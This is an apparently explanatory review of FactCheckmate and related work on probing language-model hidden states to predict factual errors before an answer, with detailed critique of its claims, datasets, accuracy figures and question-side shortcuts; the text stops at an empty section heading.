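# FactCheckmate: predicting a language model's factual errors from its hidden states before it answers

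## Reading truthfulness from hidden states, before and after an answer

FactCheckmate uses a language model's hidden states to predict whether the model is about to answer a question wrongly, and then alters some of those states before the answer begins. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheckmate*, report more than 70% accuracy for the prediction, which uses the question alone. By their measure, answers are on average 34.4% more factual with the alteration than without it. They also present it as a new finding that hidden states signal errors before the answer begins, although several groups had already looked for such a signal.

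### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of several thousand numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with seven billion parameters. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

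In the models that FactCheckmate covers, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden states of a question's tokens are therefore complete before the model starts its answer, and the answer does not change them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand examples, saves the hidden state at some chosen layer and token, and labels each example, say as a true or a false statement. The simplest probe then computes

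p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for one label and low for the other, and the test is how well the probe does on examples it has not seen. FactCheckmate's detector is a slightly bigger version, a network with two layers.

A probe that passes this test shows that the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label. That information could be the topic or how common the wording is, rather than truth. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. Most arguments in this field are about either what the probe detects or whether the model uses it.

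"Hallucination" usually means a fluent but false statement. Alnuhait and colleagues study answers that a model gives from memory, with no document to consult, and count any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference answer as a hallucination. This includes a wrong total in a school arithmetic problem.

Two scores come up repeatedly, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples that a detector labels correctly, so it depends on the detector's cut-off between "true" and "false" and on the mix of examples. Researchers often balance the two labels so that guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) prefer AUROC in *No Answer Needed* because it measures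 how well a probe separates the two groups across every possible cut-off.

### Judging an answer that already exists

Most early probes for truthfulness were post-answer detectors, which took a complete statement, or a question with its answer, as input. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true because this helps it predict what comes next. For instance, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence.

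To look for that record, they assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they took facts from tables and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed each statement to a model, saved the hidden state at the end, trained a small network on five topics and tested it on the remaining topic. The held-out topic is the important part of the design, because a classifier that has only learned what true sentences about cities look like can't use that to judge statements about chemical elements.

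Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two open models of similar size. Each figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of five layers. When OPT was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true, its accuracy was about 54%.

The probe did worse on text that a model had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences, which three people then checked. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. The probe ranked the sentences tolerably well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, so it classified about 70% of them as true when fewer than half were. After they reset the cut-off using 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest reached 71% at the best layer. This figure is more relevant for catching a model's own errors, but it comes from a small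 sample.

An earlier method did without labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. They subtracted the average hidden state of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last, and then looked for a probe whose outputs p⁺ (for the "Yes" text) and p⁻ (for the "No" text) made this quantity small:

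[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term forces the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe trained without labels did not drop. So that model's hidden states held better information than its output.

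The probe may not have found "knowledge". The method cannot determine which end of its scale means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the better score. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a later Google DeepMind paper, proves that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency test. It also reports experiments in which the method picked out some other prominent feature of the text.

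Labelled probes had a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite work showing that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". They used very plain statements and made the test sets as unlike the training sets as they could. They trained probes only on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean. Accuracy was above 95% in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, even though the two sets share no obvious surface feature.

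Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text rather than truth. Probable text is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" as the most likely country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets with statements like this. Shifting hidden states along the direction a truth probe had found also changed the model's verdicts on statements, which is some evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. They note that, with statements this simple, they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

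All three groups took one hidden state from a fixed position, usually the last token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared positions and found that the truthfulness signal was strongest at the exact answer tokens, the few that contain the answer itself ("Columbia", in a sentence about the capital of South Carolina). AUROC at those tokens ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across models and datasets. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) takes this finding as the starting point for its analysis.

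The exact answer token is awkward to use in practice. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that finding it requires either the correct answer, which nobody has at that stage, or a second language model. They use the end of the first sentence instead, which still works better than the last token of the whole output.

### Predicting the error before the answer

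Orgad and colleagues also placed a probe at the end of the question, before the model answered. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.82, clearly above guessing and below the AUROC at the answer.

There is good reason to expect errors to be harder to detect from hidden states before an answer than after it. Azaria and Mitchell observe that a model can register a falsehood after writing it even if it couldn't have avoided it, because it commits to one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", there are very few true ways to finish the sentence, so the error develops as the model writes.

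Sampling makes things harder still. Many systems choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The question's hidden states are identical both times. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason against probing the last token of the prompt: it cannot reflect differences between sampled answers. The most a pre-answer detector can do in that setting is estimate how often the model will be right. (If the model always takes its most probable token, the question fixes the answer and this objection goes away.)

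The earliest of the pre-answer studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., July 2022), built this limit into its training data. It trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The single value of P(IK) that best fits those 30 copies is two thirds, the model's actual success rate. The predictor was a "head", an extra output attached to the network, separate from the one that produces words. They also tried a version in which the model stated its confidence in words as a percentage. They had hoped it would do much better on unfamiliar kinds of question, and left it for future work.

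Kadavath and colleagues stated that P(IK) depends on the model as well as the question, since different models know different things. Three years later, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed open models at the last token of the question. They count the P(IK) study among their two closest predecessors and describe its predictor as a similar probe. They add that its models were proprietary and that the paper came without code, so other groups could not easily build on it.

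Orgad and colleagues list three papers, which differ in what they predict, among earlier attempts to probe a model before it responds. In October 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues looked in hidden states for signs that a question has no answer. This is the weakest precedent of the three, because a question can have an answer that the model never learned. The title of Snyder and colleagues' 2024 paper, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, shows that it is a closer precedent. In June 2024, Gottesman and Geva estimated how much a model knows about a person or thing, in the words of their title, "without generating a single token".

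The fourth, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji and colleagues, July 2024), is the closest match. Its title also describes FactCheckmate's detector, which uses a model's hidden states to predict factual errors before the model answers a question.

### Was FactCheckmate first?

Alnuhait and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2024. In the June 2025 version, they write that FactCheckmate "demonstrates, for the first time, that hidden states offer early signals" of hallucination. Taken literally, this is wrong. More than two years before the first posting, Kadavath and colleagues had predicted from the question whether a model would answer correctly, and three months before it, Ji and colleagues had put the same claim in a paper's title.

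The claim also fails on a narrower reading, because Ji and colleagues' work still counts against it even if one accepts three fair distinctions: P(IK) came from an added head on a private model, answerability is a property of the question, and knowledge about an entity is a coarser target than one particular answer.

The likeliest explanation is that the authors did not know this literature. Their reference list includes none of the five papers. They do cite Orgad and colleagues, but among works that use hidden states "after generation", even though that paper also has results for the end of the question. (It appeared in the same month as FactCheckmate, so it is no precedent, only a parallel result.)

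FactCheckmate still contributes a fair amount without the claim to be first. In their main comparison, Alnuhait and colleagues ran the same pre-answer test on fifteen open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, including base and chat versions and ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They covered encyclopedic questions, academic exams, medical exams and school mathematics. Anyone can download these models and repeat the work, which was not possible with the models Kadavath and colleagues used.

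They also tested the detector on questions missing the last one, two or three tokens, and it often lost little accuracy. They take this to mean that the signal is there before the model has finished processing the question. It could equally mean that the detector responds to the topic, which is usually clear well before the final word.

Earlier researchers had changed hidden states to make a model's output more truthful; Marks and Tegmark discuss one such method, which Li and colleagues published in 2023. FactCheckmate's most distinctive addition is to change hidden states only when its detector predicts an error. A second network then computes a correction from the hidden state of the question's last token and adds it to that state before the model produces its first word.

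## How the detector works and how accurate it is

To train FactCheckmate's detector, Alnuhait and colleagues first find out which questions a particular language model gets wrong. They give the model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and compare its answer with the reference answer. The examples show the model what format to use, which matters because only an exact match counts as right. An answer of "JFK" counts as a hallucination if the reference is "John F. Kennedy", so the detector partly learns to predict differences in wording.

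Two of the datasets, MMLU (academic exams) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), are multiple-choice. Alnuhait and colleagues turn them into open questions by pairing each question with its correct option, apparently dropping the others. Some exam questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", have no sensible answer without the options.

Each label comes from a single answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, object that this can misrepresent how reliable the model is. A model's most probable answer may be right even when most of its probability is spread over many different wrong answers. The label is then "right", although the model would usually be wrong if it sampled its words (chose them partly at random). The objection matters only when a model samples its words. Like Kadavath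 and colleagues, Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample several answers to each question, in their case ten, and train on the share that are wrong. On one reading-comprehension dataset, this raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for one model and by less for the other four.

Finally, Alnuhait and colleagues discard questions until right and wrong answers are about equally common. Each language model has its own training and validation questions, but all the models share a test set. In the first version of the paper, they left Mistral-7B out of the MMLU results because it behaved differently from the others and they couldn't build a large enough shared test set. This suggests the shared set favours questions that all the models get right or all get wrong. If so, it's probably easier than a random sample, because it leaves out many borderline questions.

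### The classifier

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token's vector separately. The detector takes the feedforward output at one layer for every token of the question and averages these vectors:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens. The average goes into a network with two layers:

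p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h̄ + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ is a weight matrix, w₂ is a weight vector, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the same function as in the simplest probe. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the classifier detect combinations of features that a one-layer probe would miss. Alnuhait and colleagues train a separate classifier for each language model because, in early experiments, a classifier trained on one model's hidden states did worse on another's.

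The paper defines p as the probability that the model will hallucinate, but its rule for triggering the intervention treats a low p as a predicted error. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose one convention and use it throughout.

According to the text, the authors chose the layer by accuracy on the validation questions, and it was usually near the middle of the model. In the first version, the best of Llama2-7B's 32 layers was the 14th or the 16th, depending on the dataset. However, an appendix reports test accuracy for every layer and every way of combining the tokens. If those figures influenced the choice, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

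The detector averages over the question's tokens, whereas most earlier probes used the last token. Alnuhait and colleagues compared the options on Llama3-8B with NQ-open, a set of encyclopedic questions with answers from Wikipedia. Averaging gave 75.9% accuracy, the last token 71.0%, and taking the largest value in each position of the vectors 70.5%. When they removed the last three tokens of the question, averaging still gave 71.6%, but the last remaining token gave 51.3%, which is close to chance. When they included the answer, the last token did slightly better than the average (81.7% against 79.4%).

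### Accuracy on balanced test sets

The June 2025 version covers fifteen models and four datasets, which makes 60 combinations. The fourth dataset, GSM8K, contains school arithmetic problems told as short stories. These are the results when the detector has only the question:

| Dataset | Test questions | Accuracy, lowest to highest of 15 models | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 1,000 | 70.2–78.6% | ±3 points |
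| MMLU | 276 | 79.6–96.9% | ±4 points |
| MedMCQA | 300 | 67.6–79.3% | ±5 points |
| GSM8K | 156 | 66.0–80.4% | ±7 points |

The last column is this report's own calculation, using the standard formula for a 95% range, 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of test questions. The calculation uses the middle of each accuracy range, so the error for a particular model can be slightly larger or smaller.

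The lowest of the 60 scores, 66.0% on GSM8K, has a range of about 59% to 73%, so guessing is not a plausible explanation for any of them. This is the best evidence for the detector, which needs only a small network and hidden states that the model computes anyway. It beats guessing for every model, even on GSM8K, where failure would not have been surprising because a model can make a mistake at any step of a calculation that it hasn't started yet.

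The abstract gives the detector's accuracy as "over 70%", which is a fair description of a typical result. Accuracy is over 70% for 54 of the 60 combinations, and the six exceptions are all on MedMCQA or GSM8K. Given the sampling error, none of the six is clearly below 70%, but a GSM8K score of 73% isn't clearly above it either. The test sets, especially GSM8K's, are too small to rank the models.

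Some of the scores also don't fit the stated test sizes. A single run on 156 questions can't produce GSM8K's top score of 80.4%, because 125 correct predictions give 80.1% and 126 give 80.8%. The figures may be averages over several training runs, or the test sets may differ slightly from those stated. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), which also uses balanced data, avoids this doubt by repeating each experiment with five random seeds and reporting the spread.

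### Adding the answer, or cutting the question short

Alnuhait and colleagues also ran the detector on the question and the model's answer together. They expected this to be more accurate because the detector has more information, and it usually is. But in 19 of the 60 combinations, the detector was more accurate with the question alone. The clearest case is Gemma-7B on MMLU, where accuracy was 96.9% with the question alone and 92.2% with the answer included, a difference of about 13 questions out of 276.

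Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, so the setting with the answer is evidently not the upper bound it was meant to be. Some of the 19 cases are probably noise, and averaging over tokens is another likely reason. If a question has 40 tokens and its answer has three, the answer contributes only 7% of the average, even though Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the answer's tokens. A small gap between the two settings is weak evidence that errors are almost as predictable before an answer as after it, because a better post-answer detector might widen the gap.

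The tests on shortened questions better support FactCheckmate's claim that the signal appears early. In the first version, removing the last three tokens lowered the detector's accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across 17 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.8% for Mistral-7B on NQ-open and didn't change for Llama2-13B on MMLU. The largest drop was 7.3 points, for Llama3.1-8B on NQ-open.

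### What changed between the two versions

The first version of FactCheckmate, from October 2024, covered six models and did not include arithmetic. It reported a detector accuracy of 66.3% for Llama2-7B on MMLU. The June 2025 version reports 91.9% for the same model and dataset, which lowers the error rate from about one in three to one in twelve.

The new figure comes from different data. The MMLU set shrank from 3,182 questions to 1,844, which would normally make a classifier worse. Alnuhait and colleagues do not appear to explain why the figure jumped.

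On NQ-open, the range across models hardly changed, from 70.0–76.7% in the first version to 70.2–78.6% in the second. On MMLU, the lowest score in the second version (79.6%) is well above the highest in the first (71.5%). A better classifier should have helped on both datasets, so the most likely cause is a change in which MMLU questions went into the data. Perhaps the questions that models get wrong are now easier to recognise by subject or wording. In the first version, including the answer also raised MMLU scores by 11 points on average, whereas in the second the question alone can give a higher score than the question with the answer.

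This makes the MMLU scores the least trustworthy of the four sets, even though they are the highest. Without them, accuracy is typically in the seventies.

The June version also mixes old and new results. Its main comparison gives 70.2% for Llama3-8B on NQ-open, the lowest of the fifteen models, but its comparison of averaging with other methods still uses the first version's 75.9%, so the evidence for averaging comes from the older experiment. In the first version, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B have identical scores on MedMCQA questions cut by one, two and three tokens (68.3%, 67.8% and 70.1%), which looks like a copying mistake. None of these problems overturns the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on any single number.

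### When most of the answers are wrong

Outside a balanced test set, a model may get far more than half of its answers right, or far fewer. The June version includes one breakdown that shows what happens then, for Llama3.1-8B on MedMCQA. It covers 1,362 questions, and "positive" means a predicted error:

| | Detector predicts an error | Detector predicts a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 672 | 505 |
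| Model is right | 9 | 176 |

The detector predicted an error 681 times and was correct 672 times, a precision of 0.987. But it caught only 672 of the model's 1,177 errors, a recall of 0.571. Its overall accuracy was 62.3%, whereas predicting an error every time would be 86% accurate.

High precision is also easier to reach here than it sounds, because flagging questions at random would give 0.86. The model still answers 505 (74%) of the 681 unflagged questions incorrectly.

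For the same model and dataset, the main comparison reports 76.2%. The two figures are compatible, because accuracy depends on the mix of questions:

accuracy = e × recall + (1 − e) × specificity

Here e is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that the detector correctly does not flag, which is 176 of 185, or 0.951. With e at 0.5, the formula gives 76.1%, almost exactly the published score. With e at 0.864, the actual share, it gives 62.3%. The same detector scores lower in the second case because the mix contains many more errors, which it often misses.

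Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses it because its classes are uneven. It is a reasonable summary of how well a detector separates two groups, but it doesn't predict how often the detector will be right in use. Uneven data also make trivial rules look accurate. In *HaloProbe* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, a classifier that labels everything as correct scores over 84%.

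Part of the problem is calibration, which a simple correction would partly fix. Training on balanced data in effect builds in an error rate of one half. If p is otherwise a sound estimate of the probability of an error, multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by e/(1 − e), which is 6.4 here, corrects for the real error rate e. The cut-off on p that gives the best accuracy then falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. The detector would flag many more questions, missing fewer errors but raising more false alarms. For a model that is usually right, the cut-off would have to rise above 0.5.

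This requires knowing the error rate in advance, and that rate may change from one use to the next. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors that mark false passages in finished text. These detectors tended to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data regardless of what they were tested on, and the paper concludes that balancing the classes is not enough.

In this breakdown, the detector flags exactly half of the questions, 681 of 1,362. That could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the set were balanced and the labels for false positives and false negatives had been swapped. In that case, recall would be 0.987, precision would be 0.571, and the trivial rule would score only 50%. The close match with the published 76.2% suggests that the labels are correct as printed. Accuracy on these questions is 62.3% either way.

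AUROC avoids much of this problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares detectors across datasets with different proportions of errors, so it uses AUROC as its main measure.

The closest thing to an outside test of FactCheckmate's detector comes from Miftakhova and Zaytsev, who trained a probe on the averaged hidden states of the prompt and credited the design to Alnuhait and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.64 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to about 60% accuracy on balanced data, and 75% accuracy would require an AUROC of about 0.83.

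That is a big shortfall, but it isn't a failed replication, because the setup was different. Their probe had one layer of weights instead of two, and it read the language model's last layer instead of a middle layer chosen for the purpose. They also supplied a passage containing the answer, so the model didn't have to recall it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same probe scored 0.64 and 0.69 on two models without a passage. Predictions based on question length alone scored 0.59 and 0.60.

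## Whether the detector reads the model's knowledge or only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built a dataset of questions about the birth years of notable people, such as the South African politician Thabo Mbeki. Suppose one language model learned Mbeki's birth year in training and another did not. A detector that can tell whether a model has learned the fact should predict a right answer from the first model and an error from the second. A detector that has only learned that models tend to get politicians' birth years wrong will predict an error from both.

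A detector could reach the 70% to 80% accuracy typical of FactCheckmate whether it uses the model's knowledge or only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate two kinds of information. Question-side information, such as the topic, form and general difficulty of the question, is the same whichever model answers. Model-side information, such as whether the model has learned the fact, depends on the model. The hidden states over a question contain both, and a probe will use whatever best predicts the labels in its training data.

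If FactCheckmate's detector relies only on information in the question, it doesn't need hidden states. An ordinary text classifier could do the same job, even for models whose hidden states are private. The detector would also probably fail on unfamiliar topics, and we would learn little from its accuracy about how language models work.

### The word-embedding test

Alnuhait and colleagues tested this objection on Llama-2-7B with MedMCQA. They trained the same classifier on the model's word embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer. This classifier was 52.3% accurate, compared with 70.9% for one trained on a middle layer in the same version of the paper. They conclude that the difficulty of the question is "not a contributing factor" to the detector's accuracy.

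For this model and dataset, the individual words in a question are not enough to predict errors. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the average over a question records which words it contains but not their order or how they fit together. The classifier scored 52.3% on these averages, which is indistinguishable from guessing because the sampling error with 593 test questions is about four points either way. It reached 63.9% when the model's answer was included, so the low score wasn't simply due to a broken classifier.

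But the conclusion is much too strong, because a question's difficulty usually depends on how its words combine. "Does drug A raise the level of drug B?" and the same question with the drugs swapped have identical average embeddings, yet one interaction may be in standard textbooks while the other is obscure. A middle layer can represent that difference whether or not the model knows either answer.

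Using MedMCQA also favours the claim that the detector reads the model's knowledge. All its questions are medical, so their words carry less information about the topic than they would in NQ-open, which draws on all of Wikipedia. A harder test would replace the word embeddings with a separate model that processes whole sentences but has no access to the language model under study.

### Predicting a model's errors without using the model

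Seo and colleagues ran that harder test on Llama-3-8B. They passed each question through Sentence-BERT, a network about 350 times smaller than Llama that turns a sentence into a single vector, and trained a classifier to predict from this vector whether Llama would answer correctly. The classifier's only information about Llama came from labels recording which training questions it had got right, so it had no access to Llama's hidden states.

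AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. FactCheckmate's main comparison uses none of these datasets, so the results don't measure how much of FactCheckmate's accuracy comes from the question. But if scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs correspond to about 62% to 75% accuracy on balanced data. A large part of a typical FactCheckmate score could therefore come from the question.

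One cue is the type of answer a question asks for. On the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-no questions but only 40% of questions asking for a number. Another cue is whether a question has several correct answers. One question in the ParaRel dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, so a classifier can learn to predict an error whenever a question asks for someone's field of work. FactCheckmate's classifier could use a similar cue because its labels require an exact match, so questions whose answers have several acceptable wordings will have more correct answers marked wrong.

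Question length is a cruder and much weaker cue. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that length alone gave an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 across five models and three datasets, while their best pre-answer probe scored between 0.59 and 0.86. However, for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, length beat all of their pre-answer hidden-state probes. Their best probe learns how much weight to give each token and is trained on the error rate over ten sampled answers. Training on an error rate doesn't show whether the probe reads the model's knowledge or only the question, because a hard question can have a high error rate for every model.

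To estimate how much comes from the model, Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from that of a probe trained on Llama's hidden states:

model-side part ≈ AUROC(hidden-state probe) − AUROC(sentence encoder)

The subtraction relies on three debatable assumptions: that the encoder extracts the same information about the question as Llama, that it has too little knowledge for its own gaps to resemble Llama's, and that the contributions of the question and the model's knowledge are additive. If Llama's hidden states represent how famous a person is and the small encoder misses this, the subtraction counts a property of the question as the model's knowledge, which makes the estimate too high.

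Overlap between the two kinds of information has the opposite effect, making the difference understate how much the probe reads from the model's knowledge. A famous person's birth year is easy for models in general and probably known to this model in particular, so both kinds of information predict a right answer. The subtraction attributes all of that shared predictive power to the question. AUROC also can't exceed 1, so a strong encoder leaves a probe little room to do better. The differences are best treated as rough estimates.

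Seo and colleagues then removed some of the obvious cues. They dropped question types that are easy to guess, or tested on topics that were absent from the training data:

| Dataset | Questions | Sentence encoder | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | All | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | No yes-no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka | Same, on new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
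| HotpotQA | All | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| ParaRel | All | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | New topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain | All | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | New topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(For the full Mintaka and HotpotQA sets, the paper prints differences of 0.085 and 0.122, which don't match its own scores. The table uses the recalculated values.)

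The results give both readings some support. The probe scores 0.888 on ParaRel, but the encoder almost matches it, and the probe drops to 0.703 on new topics. The first score alone would badly overstate how much the probe detects about Llama's knowledge. But the probe beats the encoder in every row, and its lead grows on ParaRel and HotpotQA when the cues are gone. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe then relies more on model-side information, though some of the growth may only reflect that lower scores leave more room for a lead. On Explain, which asks for long descriptive answers, the lead shrinks.

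They also tried a much simpler signal. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. On new topics, this average scored 0.755 on Mintaka and 0.731 on ParaRel, slightly better than the probe. A single number can encode little about the topic, so it probably largely reflects the model's own confidence. If so, useful information about the model itself is available before the answer starts, and a probe trained in the usual way can miss some of it.

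### Taking a probe to new kinds of question

The best reply to the question-side reading comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who compared hidden states with a much stronger text encoder. They used an OpenAI embedding model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether a given language model would answer correctly. Their hidden-state probe was deliberately simple. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the question, separately for questions the model got right and wrong, and used the difference as a direction:

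w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that h lies further towards the "right" side. They trained both methods on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and tested them on TriviaQA and five other datasets. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test questions | Question embedding | Hidden-state probe |
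|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.534 |

On familiar trivia, a probe that reads the question embedding scores higher than one that reads the hidden states. The same is true for four of the other five models, all but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. So a high score on the kind of question a probe was trained on is no evidence that the probe needs hidden states, and this is the kind of score FactCheckmate's main comparison measures.

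The order reverses on the next four datasets, where the hidden-state probe beats the question embedding in 23 of 24 comparisons across all six models. A detector that had only learned which trivia topics are hard would be unlikely to work on the locations of cities, let alone on sums. This is good evidence that hidden states contain something more general than the topic.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the classifiers differ as well as the inputs. The embedding classifier fits a weight to each of its 3,072 numbers, while the hidden-state probe only takes a difference of averages. Simpler methods often transfer better. Using the difference of averages on the question embeddings would show how much this matters.

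It is also unclear what the direction represents. Among the questions about notable people that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, which could reflect fame as much as knowledge. But scores tended to be lower when models answered "I don't know" than when they gave ordinary wrong answers. This fits a measure of the model's own confidence better than a measure of topic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some probes learn cues specific to a dataset, because the directions they found on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another.

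None of this carries over to GSM8K, where their probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for the six models. FactCheckmate's detector scores well above chance on GSM8K, but it was trained on that dataset, so it may have learned what makes a school arithmetic problem hard, such as the number of steps, instead of a general sign that the model is about to be wrong.

Other recent probes show similar limits. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them together with a probe, leaving the model unchanged. The pre-answer version beat an ordinary post-answer probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But when they trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third, its AUROC was 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on medical questions and 0.52 on GSM8K. The ordinary probe did no better overall, scoring between 0.51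 and 0.57. This is a harsher test than going from trivia to cities, because the datasets differ in answer format as well as subject. The results still suggest that a probe's accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

The best transfer results come from *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), which tests probes on Hinglish, an everyday mixture of Hindi and English. Probes trained on Hindi or English scored between 0.876 and 0.953 on Hinglish before the answer, and between 0.924 and 0.991 after it. At first sight, the signal seems not to depend on the wording.

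But Singh made the 2,242 Hinglish items by replacing some words in 2,242 Hindi ones, so a probe trained on the Hindi set has been trained on a version of every test question, along with a label for the same model's answer. A probe that had learned only which questions were hard would transfer very well to the Hinglish set. The labels are also very uneven. Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly, so the probe's scores for Mistral depend on at most 22 correct answers. And the models were given a passage containing the answer, so their errors were failures to use a text, not gaps in memory. The study shows that a probe can still work when the wording changes, which is compatible with it reading either the model's knowledge or only the question.

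Hidden states are less clearly useful for finding words in a text that its source document doesn't support. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, cites AUROC scores of 0.733 and 0.836 for two methods that use a model's internal activations. Itkin's detector, which uses only the text and outside models, reached 0.840. These results aren't direct evidence against FactCheckmate, because predicting whether a model will answer wrongly from memory is a different task, and the three methods may not have been tested in quite the same way.

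Itkin cites a more relevant finding from Cheang and colleagues (2025), that internal signals for right and wrong answers became indistinguishable when a model had partial knowledge of a subject. A model may have learned plenty about Thabo Mbeki but not his birth year. A probe that detects the model's familiarity with him would fail in such a case, even though familiarity is information about the model and not only the question. A probe can therefore "sense what the model knows" without detecting whether it has the particular fact.

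### FactCheckmate on unseen datasets and models

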